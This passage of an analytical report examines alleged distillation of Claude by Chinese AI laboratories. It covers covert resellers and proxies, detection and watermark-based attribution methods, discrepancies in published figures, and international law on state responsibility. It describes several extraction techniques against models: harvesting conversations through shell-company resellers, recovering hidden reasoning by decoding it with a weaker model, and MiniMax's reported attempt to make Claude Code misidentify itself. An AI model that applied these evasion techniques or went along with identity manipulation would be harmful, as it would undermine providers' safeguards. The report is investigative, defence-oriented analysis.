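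Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic could therefore examine some of SenseTime's own activity. A buyer that never used Claude would leave no requests of its own to investigate, and Anthropic would have to learn of the purchase from a vendor, an informant or the finished model.

Tom's Hardware points out that purchased conversation logs are harder to stop because the original users were legitimate. For example, someone in a permitted country might use Claude through a writing app that pays for its access and whose account settings permit no data collection. The app's developer could still store and sell the conversations. The developer would probably be breaking Anthropic's terms, but the user would not.

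A buyer may not know where the data came from. Qian found several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their source was unclear. They could have come from a researcher's experiment or from a reseller's server.

A laboratory can also run the intermediary itself. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose its connection to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to harvest conversations. The choice of models only weakly supports that inference, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller that only wanted to make money might also stick to American ones. The hidden ownership is harder to explain, although MiniMax may have been hiding a business that broke Anthropic's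 rules, whether or not it kept the data. Direct evidence would be MiniMax's training files, or records showing conversations moving from the shell company to its laboratory.

### Who loses access

False positives are hard to count in mixed traffic because one account can carry requests from several customers. Suppose a reseller serves 5,000 customers through 1,000 accounts, and one customer, a laboratory, sends 20% of the requests. The reseller's software spreads the laboratory's requests evenly, so all 1,000 accounts carry part of its collection. If the provider bans them all, it can record 1,000 correct decisions and no false positives, even though the other 4,999 customers, who were not collecting anything for the laboratory, lose their access. If the provider attributes all the traffic to the laboratory, it overstates the size of the campaign fivefold.

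Most of these people may have had no right to use the model. The ban would then be a correct response to unauthorised resale, but accusing the banned users of distillation would be wrong in nearly every case. This matters when a provider reports the number of accounts in a campaign to the public or to a government. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic's September report does not explain how it counted the pool's exchanges.

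In another case from the same report, a China-based studio that used resellers had Claude write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for fake personas on dating apps. This use was large, automated and deceptive, but not distillation. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of use that it connected with state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says that state actors of concern routinely use relays to get around its access controls, so even someone who connects through a relay and works for the state may not be building training data.

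Employees of large Chinese companies also access Claude indirectly. Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026).

Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the market by treating these networks as tools a few laboratories designed to extract American models. Alibaba's shared pool supports her view. The MiniMax case, if Anthropic is right about it, supports the opposite view for at least one network. KEYT reports that US security agencies said in September that Chinese AI companies "use a gray market of proxies", which is compatible with both views. A provider therefore has to establish whether a laboratory owns the network or buys from it before blaming the laboratory for all of the network's traffic.

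Bans can also affect people who never dealt with a reseller. Anthropic says these services often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. Closing such an account stops the thief but may also interrupt the owner's software. A relay's customers, by contrast, might hardly notice a ban, because Moonshot could go back to answering them with Kimi.

Replayed conversations could also implicate uninvolved users. Suppose a programmer in Germany tries the same coding task on MiMo and on her own Claude account, and Xiaomi later replays the MiMo session through Claude. Her account and Xiaomi's accounts would contain the same unusual text. A provider that links accounts by shared prompts could treat hers as part of the campaign, even though Xiaomi had used her work without telling her.

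### Telling an aggregator from a covert reseller

Some intermediaries are legitimate. Aggregators such as OpenRouter charge standard rates under transparent agreements with the providers, according to Qian. Their traffic can still resemble a covert reseller's because both combine requests from many unrelated customers, so the differences that help tell them apart are mostly outside the requests.

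| What to check | Legitimate aggregator | Covert reseller | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The provider has an agreement that allows resale | No such agreement | A contract does not show what each customer does |
| Company and route | Verifiable company; published route to the model | Often an unidentified individual; no published route | A shell company can hide its owner |
| End users | The aggregator can tell customers apart and answer questions about them | The provider sees only the reseller's accounts | Aggregators may withhold customer details by default |
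| Retention terms | Published rules on storing, selling and training on conversations | Often no legal documents | Outsiders cannot easily check what a server keeps |
| Price | Close to the official price | Often 70–90% lower | Genuine discounts; several possible causes of a very low price |

Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper, so a provider that sends questions to a reseller may get no reply.

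The contract is the easiest item to check because the provider has its own copy, but it shows only whether the intermediary may resell the model. To find out whether one of the intermediary's customers is distilling the model, the provider needs to separate that customer's requests from everyone else's. An aggregator could attach a stable code to each customer's requests without revealing names. The provider could then examine one customer's use over time and ask the aggregator to suspend only that customer. A dishonest reseller could invent the codes, so they would be useful only if the provider could audit them.

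Retention terms matter most when an intermediary might sell conversations, because the provider cannot detect a sale from the requests. A contract could forbid the intermediary to sell conversations or use them for training, and could require it to delete them after a fixed period, but the provider could not verify compliance without access to the intermediary's systems. Ownership deserves a separate check, because MiniMax's alleged shell company could have presented itself as a registered business with ordinary terms.

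Even an honest routing service can pass conversations to a company that misuses them. Anthropic says that many of the sessions Xiaomi replayed came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. In those cases, the customer had chosen Xiaomi's model, MiMo, and the service had delivered the request as asked. Any contract the service had with Anthropic would have covered requests to Claude, not what Xiaomi did with requests to MiMo.

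## Finding the organisation behind the accounts

A provider that has grouped suspicious accounts still has to find out who runs them. It can look for data that identifies the people sending the requests, which can show that a company was behind them. It can also test whether a rival's finished model learned from the provider's outputs. Proving that covert requests trained a particular model takes both kinds of evidence.

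### From the accounts to a company

Anthropic says it attributed its February cases to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "with high confidence". It relied on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It did not publish the underlying records.

Request metadata is information sent with a prompt, which may include the name of the program that sent it, a user ID that the customer's software fills in, or a file path from a programmer's computer. Anthropic says metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It doesn't say which details matched, and the strength of the evidence depends on them. An unusual username that an engineer also uses on a public code site would be strong evidence, but "zhang.wei" would fit thousands of people.

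Metadata can also point to the wrong person. Programmers copy published code, sometimes including settings that contain the original author's name, so a university team using a DeepSeek researcher's script could send his username with every request. The customer's software writes much of this data, so an operator who wanted to incriminate a rival could also insert such a name. Several different slips in different accounts over several weeks are much harder to explain as a copied setting or planted evidence.

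Identifying a researcher doesn't establish that the employer was involved, since engineers also have private projects. A private project becomes implausible when several colleagues appear in the same accounts or the volume costs more than any of them could afford. Model names can also lead investigators to suspect the wrong company. A Shanghai university team trained Alibaba's Qwen on o1's answers, so its files would have been full of Alibaba's model names, although Alibaba didn't run the project.

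Network addresses are most useful when an operator makes a mistake. If someone who normally connects through a proxy logs in once from the office, the provider can look up which organisation holds the office's address. But many addresses belong to companies that rent out servers. Alibaba runs one of the largest cloud services in China, so an address registered to Alibaba Cloud may show only that one of its customers sent the request. In the Alibaba case, residential proxies would have made much of the traffic appear to come from the homes of people who were not involved.

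Payment details played a smaller part in the published cases. They helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts together, but Anthropic does not say that it identified DeepSeek from a card. Tracing a virtual card or a reseller's card would lead to an intermediary, and tracing a stolen card would lead to its owner.

Infrastructure means the servers, domain names and routing software that requests pass through. Anthropic used it, along with metadata, to identify MiniMax. But several companies may use the same infrastructure, as Anthropic says Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did. If Anthropic had recognised a Xiaomi engineer in one of the shared accounts and looked no further, it could have blamed Xiaomi for Alibaba's traffic.

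A report from another provider is valuable if that provider reached its conclusion independently. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation and had used disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. This broadly matches Anthropic's account, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If one provider receives a list of addresses labelled "DeepSeek" and finds the same addresses in its own logs, it has confirmed that the operator used both services, but not that the operator was DeepSeek.

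Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap. Chinese laboratories release models so often that a match is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every 13 weeks, and an investigator counts a match if a campaign ended in the six weeks before a release. A campaign run by somebody else would still match 46% of the time, and with five such laboratories, two or three would match by chance. Timing can therefore support an identification made on other grounds, which is how Anthropic says it used the comparison, but it can't single out one company. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had predicted the release date and the new model's strengths from the traffic, which it had the opportunity to do because it detected the campaign before the release.

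Anthropic does not say how it linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. Its September report describes how the operators disguised themselves and calls them "affiliated with Alibaba". The content of their requests may have identified them, since Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build reinforcement-learning environments and research model architecture. Engineers who ask a model for help with code tend to send it internal file names, server addresses and plans. The report also describes why Zhipu's employees switched models, which suggests that Anthropic could read their discussions or instructions.

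Such material is hard to fake at length, but in a relay's traffic it may come from a customer rather than the operator. An investigator should therefore look for work that only the operator would do, such as repairing the software that distributes prompts among the accounts.

### Traces that a watermark leaves in a student

The other line of evidence comes from testing the released model. The results are easiest to interpret if the provider watermarked its outputs with a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words.

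Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a common watermarking design in 2023. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before the teacher writes each token. The teacher then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student trained on such text picks up a faint version of this preference.

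To test a suspected student, the provider collects its answers and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens examined, g is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A student that never learned from watermarked text should produce about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds that. If half the vocabulary is green and the provider examines 10,000 tokens, it would expect 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If it finds 5,200, z is 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

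The formula assumes that the tokens are independent, so a student that keeps repeating one green phrase could score high by accident. Sander and colleagues avoided this by counting each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. When they could download the student's weights, they detected the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the student's training text carried it, meaning that an unexposed student would score that high less than once in 100,000 tests. The student may have learned from watermarked answers that somebody else published, so this result does not make the developer 99.999% likely to be guilty.

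A provider could narrow this down by using a separate key for the accounts it suspects. If a trace of that key later appeared in a laboratory's model, it would connect the model to those accounts, provided nobody had sold or published the answers they received.

Watermarks are useless for answers collected before the provider started watermarking. Further training can also often weaken or remove a watermark's trace, according to research cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

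A teacher may also have an accidental fingerprint. Rawat and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use Unicode characters outside the basic English set more often than other models do. They replaced these characters with codes in a copy of o1's answers. They then measured how much lower a probability a student assigned to the copy than to the original, after correcting for the probabilities that an earlier version of the same student assigned to each.

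The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students distilled from o1. The largest gap among nine comparison models that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3 was 0.037. But three of those nine, all from Google's Gemma 3 family, had gaps statistically distinguishable from zero, so an investigator who relied on statistical significance alone would have accused all three. Rawat and colleagues regard the fingerprint as a cue that needs other evidence, partly because they tested it on only 100 questions from one collection.

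### Tracing a teacher without a watermark

Most suspected students learned from teachers that had no known watermark, so researchers have looked for more general resemblances between student and teacher. The simplest method checks which teacher's answers the student assigns the highest probability. It works badly because some teachers write predictable text, to which every model assigns a high probability. When Rawat and colleagues tried it on students of three known teachers, it identified the right teacher for 29% of the students of Llama 3.3 and for none of the others.

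Their solution is to compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For an answer y that candidate teacher T gives to a question x, the score is

f(T) = loss of the earlier version on y − loss of the student on y

The loss is a model's average surprise per token, which training reduces. A teacher's score is the earlier version's loss on that teacher's answers minus the student's loss on them. Suppose the earlier version's loss on Claude's answers was 1.5 and the student's is 1.2, which gives Claude a score of 0.3. If the losses on another teacher's answers are 1.5 and 1.4, that teacher scores 0.1, so the student has moved further toward Claude. Comparing the student with its earlier version keeps a teacher from scoring higher just because its answers are easy for any model to predict.

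Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small students and tested the method on the 19 that had improved. It correctly identified each student's teacher from four candidates, even when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. The signal appeared after as few as 32 training examples. The method also identified DeepSeek's R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly available students.

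To rule out luck, they counted how often the true teacher had the highest score on a single question. With K candidates and no real signal, it should win one question in K. The chance of at least w wins on N questions is then

p = Σ C(N, j) (1/K)^j (1 − 1/K)^(N − j), summed from j = w to j = N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of N. The smallest p-value in the experiments with four candidates was 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, which is what the formula gives when the true teacher wins all 200 questions. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation. A more realistic danger is that the true teacher isn't among the candidates and the method names the closest substitute.

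Rawat and colleagues tested whether their detector would name the wrong teacher when the true one was removed from the candidates. The detector names a teacher only if its lead over the runner-up clearly exceeds a threshold and the result is the same on two collections of questions. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, the detector identified the true teacher for 13 of the 19 students and never named another model in its place. When the teacher was new to the detector, it wrongly named another model for five of the 19. Investigators of a newly released commercial model would often face this second situation.

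*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test and reported worse results for the same method. The method identified the true teacher in 11 of 19 cases and wrongly identified a substitute in three, or in ten when the teacher was new. Jang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to optimise this one, but the difference suggests that its error rates depend on how the test is set up.

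Their own method, SCOUT, needs only text. It replaces every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. The counts from many answers form a grammatical profile of each candidate teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues had used similar patterns in *Who Taught You That?* (2025), where they trained a classifier to assign a student's answers to teachers. SCOUT dispenses with the classifier and calculates

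Z(S, T) = average over the questions of [δ(S, T) − μ(T)] / σ(T)

Here δ(S, T) is the distance between the student's answer and the teacher's profile, μ(T) is the average distance between that profile and the other candidates' answers to the same question, and σ(T) is how much those distances normally vary. The correction matters because a teacher with a bland style is close to every model. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score, but gives no verdict if the runner-up is too close.

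SCOUT was designed for students that were trained further after the distillation. Jang and colleagues tested it on 12 public models that other groups had built on students of R1, mostly by reinforcement learning with no further answers from R1. SCOUT traced all 12 to R1, using either math or conversation questions. The method that compares a student with its earlier version also traced all 12 on math questions when it had the version from before the distillation. With a version from just after the distillation, it traced only three, because most of the change had already happened. On conversation questions it traced none or four, depending on the collection.

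In that experiment, R1 was always among the candidates and SCOUT had to choose one of them. A separate test on newly distilled students allowed SCOUT to give no verdict. It identified the true teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on math and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, and named no teacher when the true one was not among the candidates. With zero errors in 19 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%.

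Investigators would face harder conditions than these. Successive versions of one model write alike, and Jang and colleagues found that adding close relatives of the teacher to the candidates made SCOUT much less able to identify the right one. They found that further fine-tuning can make the original teacher impossible to identify, so a negative result doesn't clear a developer. They did not test SCOUT against an operator who rewrites the teacher's answers to disguise their style.

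Hidden reasoning is a more immediate obstacle. R1 was a convenient teacher for these experiments because it shows its full reasoning trace. When Rawat and colleagues hid the traces and used only R1's final answers, their method failed on every public student. An outsider testing a model for signs of Claude would be in a similar position. Anthropic has Claude's full traces and could run the test itself, but its February post and September cases don't report such a test or a watermark. Getting the student's weights is less of a problem, since many Chinese models are open-weight. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that requires the student's weights but not the teacher's.

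### What a match with the teacher leaves open

A positive result would be evidence that the teacher's answers influenced the student's training data, but it would not show how. The laboratory may have queried the teacher itself, bought conversations from a reseller or downloaded a public dataset. The student may also have acquired the teacher's traits through another student model, as Inkling may have acquired Claude's through Kimi. An investigator who left Kimi off the list of candidates might then wrongly accuse Inkling's developer of querying Claude.

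The distillation identified may also have been permitted. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found that DeepSeek's R1 was the best match among the candidates. They call this finding preliminary. Even if it is right, Alibaba would have broken no terms, because DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that allows distillation. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the question, though the method and code are public.

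A model from another company introducing itself as Claude or ChatGPT is much weaker evidence of distillation than the statistical tests, though it is often what makes people suspect it. A language model answers "Who are you?" with whatever its training and instructions make likely, and the web has many conversations in which an assistant says it is Claude. A model trained on those pages could say the same even if its developer never sent Claude a request. A developer that did collect Claude's answers could find and delete the name with a simple search, so a model that gives its own name may still have been distilled from Claude.

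Instructions can also change the name a model gives itself. NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product. An app built on one company's model may also present it under another name. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, a "Kimi" that called itself Claude might actually have been Claude.

To test how strong a model's claim to be Claude is as evidence, an investigator could ask many models the same question, including some whose developers are known not to have queried Claude. Running the suspected model from its downloaded weights would rule out the possibility that its service was relaying questions to Claude. If the comparison models claimed to be Claude nearly as often as the suspected model did, the likelihood ratio would be close to one, and the claim would be little evidence that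 the suspected model's developer had queried Claude.

### Whether the published figures agree

Nobody outside the providers and governments can examine the account records, but anyone can check the public allegations against each other. These are Anthropic's counts:

| Accused company | When published | Period counted | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 | No separate figure |
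| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May–July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak; nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | September | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay |
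| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten days of reasoning extraction |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The June figures for Alibaba come from a letter to two US senators, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes. The letter and the September report both cover 1 May to 5 June, so adding their totals would count some exchanges twice.

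The two totals can both be right. The letter's figure is an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if the September total includes all of those exchanges, more than 122 million remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is below the reported peak of nearly 3 million, but it would mean the campaign more than tripled its pace after Anthropic wrote to the senators. Alternatively, Anthropic may later have found more of Alibaba's traffic from the earlier weeks. Anthropic has not explained the difference.

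The account numbers measure different things. The total of almost 25,000 accounts covers 45 days, during which Anthropic may have banned many accounts and the operators may have replaced them, while 3,500 is the number active at the peak. Dividing the September exchanges by the peak number of accounts, or the June exchanges by the size of the first pool, would give a meaningless average.

Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, and later attributed 80 times as many to it from two weeks of July alone. The increase may mean that DeepSeek collected much more, or that Anthropic became better at detecting its activity.

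The agencies' advisory has more serious problems with dates. The agencies say the distillation for R1 and V3 ended in mid-2025, but DeepSeek's list includes models released after that. Besides GPT-5, it includes Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September. Of the 12 models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

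An innocent explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for later versions too. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 before the end of the year. The MiniMax entry supports this reading. According to it, MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to improve M2, which MiniMax had released in October. MiniMax released M2.1 in December, so the agencies probably used "M2" to mean the whole series.

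That would explain the names of the students but not the period, because nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The collection probably continued for longer than the advisory states. The mistake doesn't show that DeepSeek distilled nothing, but it weakens the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and most of the listed models came out too late to influence V3.

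The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as Inkling's. Moonshot could therefore have distilled it without opening an account, using a proxy or breaching OpenAI's API terms. The agencies may have listed every American model they saw Moonshot use, whether or not the use was forbidden. The other entries could still be right, but the length of the list does not show the extent of any wrongdoing.

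Anthropic's and the agencies' accounts also differ on Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. Anthropic's September report says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and describes this in its account of Zhipu, which abandoned the attempt. It says Moonshot's relay sent the vast majority of requests to Opus. The agencies may have evidence from another source, such as a cloud platform, and Anthropic may have left some cases out of its report. Either way, Fable's answers could have contributed only to the last weeks of K3's training, because Fable 5 appeared in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July.

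OpenAI has made a separate accusation against Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI traced an effort to extract hidden reasoning back to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw up to 16,000 requests using one technique, from more than 4,000 users, and it later found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but was unsure whether all the users belonged to the same group. The surge came a week after K3's release, so the answers cannot have trained the released version. Answers to earlier requests might have, or Moonshot might have been collecting data for its next model.

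OpenAI's caution about the wider group is reasonable, because techniques for extracting reasoning can spread among unrelated users. Four requests per user is also low for a single operator collecting data, although an operator might keep the number low to avoid attention. Attributing only the core group gives a smaller but more reliable total.

### What the accused companies and outsiders say

The accused companies have mostly not answered in detail. *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement by the day after Anthropic's February post. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported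 the accusation in June. Moonshot had not replied to the security news site CyberScoop in July, and it declined to comment in September. Xiaomi and DeepSeek did not answer an out-of-hours request from NDTV Profit in September.

Alibaba was describing Washington's designation of it as a Chinese military company when it said a US claim had "no basis in fact or law", so quoting the remark as a denial of distillation would be a mistake.

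An accused company's silence is weak evidence of whether the accusation is true. A company that had collected Claude's answers would have reason to stay quiet, but so would an innocent one that didn't want to disclose its training data or provoke sanctions. A useful denial would address particular facts, such as why a researcher's details appeared in the accounts, but the companies could hardly do this in public while Anthropic kept those details to itself.

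Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, made the most specific objection in Global Times. He called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is widely used, but that doesn't address the claim that Alibaba used false accounts. Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later.

The accusers also have policy interests. According to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to make it easier for laboratories to share information, to close loopholes through which Chinese laboratories obtain advanced chips, and to penalise those responsible for distillation. Anthropic already supported chip export controls, and in February it argued that Chinese laboratories' success should not count as evidence that the controls are failing, because their progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Account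 records could show how many answers a laboratory collected, but not how much of its progress came from them.

Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it reasons both to make and to avoid accusations of copying. Such accusations offer investors an explanation for how rivals caught up, but also show them that Claude can be copied. Fortune (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to the question of whether a leading laboratory can defend its advantage. Anthropic's potential gain is a reason to want outside verification, but not to assume that it invented the accounts.

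Outside researchers have so far tested only some of the claims. After US officials accused Moonshot of stealing technology for K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some praised the model's technical innovations. Both observations are compatible with the accusation, since a laboratory can innovate and distil at the same time, but there was little public evidence to examine in July.

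The closest thing to an independent check is "Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, described by the technology site The Stack. The researchers took the encrypted reasoning that American models return and sent it to a weaker model that lacked newer protections, which turned it back into readable text. This confirms that a method much like the one Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek could work. The researchers also questioned Kimi models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and found behaviour consistent with distillation from hidden reasoning. But Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, stressed that "there's no proof" and that they had only asked the models questions.

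The public case is therefore strongest against Moonshot. Two providers say they traced accounts to it, and outsiders have seen its models behave as the accusation would predict. Yet the providers may have shared information, the outsiders had no access to account records, and a model can acquire the same behaviour from purchased data. An auditor acceptable to both sides could settle much of this by examining the metadata that Anthropic and OpenAI relied on and then testing Kimi's weights against Claude's full reasoning traces, but would need Moonshot's training files to determine which answers the company used.

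## Judging whether a state directs the campaign

Investigators who know which company ran a campaign must still determine whether it acted for its government. The company might have copied a rival's model on the government's orders, with its quiet approval or without its knowledge, and the provider could receive the same requests in each case.

### Degrees of involvement

People who investigate cyberattacks have long had to judge whether a state was responsible. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) argues that analysts get stuck trying to identify the attacking machines, although policymakers often care more about which government to blame than about who carried out the attack. It proposes a spectrum of state responsibility with ten degrees. At one end, a government prohibits attacks from its territory and helps to stop them. At the other, its own forces attack together with outside groups.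 In between, governments ignore, encourage, support or order attacks.

The middle degrees are hard to tell apart from outside. Uren's example is the 2025 hack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The New York Times later attributed it to Russian hackers and raised the possibility that their government had directed them, because there was no ransom note, relations with Britain were hostile and the encryption was unusually sophisticated. Uren doubts that the government directed them, and points out that a government can also give criminals a specific target, encourage them to attack a particular industry, or leave them alone as long as they harm its adversaries. The victim might see the same attack in every case.

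Skill and scale are weak evidence that a state is involved. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, because individuals using AI now run campaigns that until recently needed many specialists. Canfil (2016) warned in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that technical methods of attribution can produce false positives, and concluded that states are likely to have backed attacks only under much narrower conditions than people usually assume. A company as large as Alibaba can also pay for thousands of accounts and the engineers to run them without government help.

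### What the law requires

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for what people and companies do. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) says the Commission's rules on attribution are widely recognised as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Four Chinese and European lawyers wrote the paper, which notes where the two sides disagree.

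Article 4 makes a state responsible for its own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. If Chinese army officers collected Claude's answers as part of their official work, China would be responsible even if they had disobeyed orders. A private laboratory could also count as an organ, but only if it depended completely on the state and had no autonomy. It would be hard to argue this about a laboratory that chooses its own products and competes with other Chinese companies for customers.

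Article 5 covers non-state bodies with legal authority to exercise governmental powers, such as a security firm that a government hires for national cyber defence. The state is responsible only for what such a body does in that role. Even a laboratory with a defence contract would be acting as an ordinary business when it collected answers to improve a chatbot it sells.

Article 8 is the most relevant to a private laboratory. It makes conduct an act of the state if the people involved were "in fact" acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Chen and colleagues treat instructions, direction and control as separate ways to meet the test.

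A state can be responsible for a company's actions even if its instructions weren't detailed, but not for what the company does beyond them. Suppose a Chinese ministry tells a laboratory to match the best American coding model, and the laboratory decides to do so by copying Claude through false accounts. The US government could argue that copying was an obvious way to carry out the order. The Chinese government could reply that it had asked for a good model and left the method to the laboratory. The state's responsibility would be much clearer if the ministry had named Claude as the model to copy.

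Direction is a continuing relationship in which the state guides a company without giving it express orders. For example, officials might review the collected answers every month and say which abilities the laboratory should target next. Courts and scholars have said less about direction than about control.

The main test for control comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but not for everything the contras did, because their general dependence and US support were not enough to show control. Under this "effective control" test, a state must control the specific operation from beginning to end and keep the power to prevent its success.

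The International Court of Justice took a similarly strict approach in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). It found that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb authorities considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing it would have greatly limited their options. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that the court nevertheless ruled that Serbia was not directly responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could depend on state subsidies and state computing power without its distillation becoming an act of the state, because officials would also have to control the collection itself.

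The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in its *Tadić* judgment (1999). A state meets this test if it finances and equips an armed group and also helps plan and supervise the group's operations. A ministry that funded a laboratory and helped plan its distillation programme might meet an equivalent test without controlling any particular campaign. But the tribunal was deciding whether an armed conflict was international, and it meant the test for organised armed groups. Some lawyers think overall control suits cyber operations better because states often work through deniable proxies, but Chen and colleagues consider it premature to say that the law has changed.

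Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards if it "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". It must do so clearly and at the highest level, so benefiting from the conduct or approving of it is not enough. A minister who praised Qwen as a national achievement would not be adopting the way Alibaba allegedly trained it. Some experts suggest that a state may also adopt an operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect it. A Chinese agency might do this by keeping a laboratory's proxy network running after American providers blocked it, but Anthropic's reports describe no such case.

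The table applies these rules to Healey's ten degrees, assuming a private laboratory is distilling a foreign model for its own product, except where officials take part.

| Healey's degree | What the government does | Is the campaign an act of the state? |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Forbids the campaign and helps to stop it | No |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it but cannot | No |
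| State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | No |
| State-encouraged | Encourages it as policy but leaves the decisions to the laboratory | No |
| State-shaped | Gives some support, such as money or computing power | No, unless it also directs or controls the campaign |
| State-coordinated | Suggests what to collect, or how | Possibly, if the suggestions amount to direction |
| State-ordered | Tells the laboratory to do it | Yes |
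| State-rogue-conducted | Officials run the campaign without authorisation | Yes, if they act in an official capacity |
| State-executed | A state body runs it | Yes |
| State-integrated | A state body and the laboratory run it together | Yes for the state body's part; for the laboratory's part, if it meets Article 8 |

The spectrum has no separate category for a government that is unaware of a campaign, and such a government would not be responsible under any of these rules.

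Under Article 2, a legal claim requires both that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's international obligations. Violating Anthropic's terms breaches a private contract, so even with proof that Beijing had ordered a campaign, Washington would have to identify a rule binding on China that the campaign broke.

### What Washington alleges

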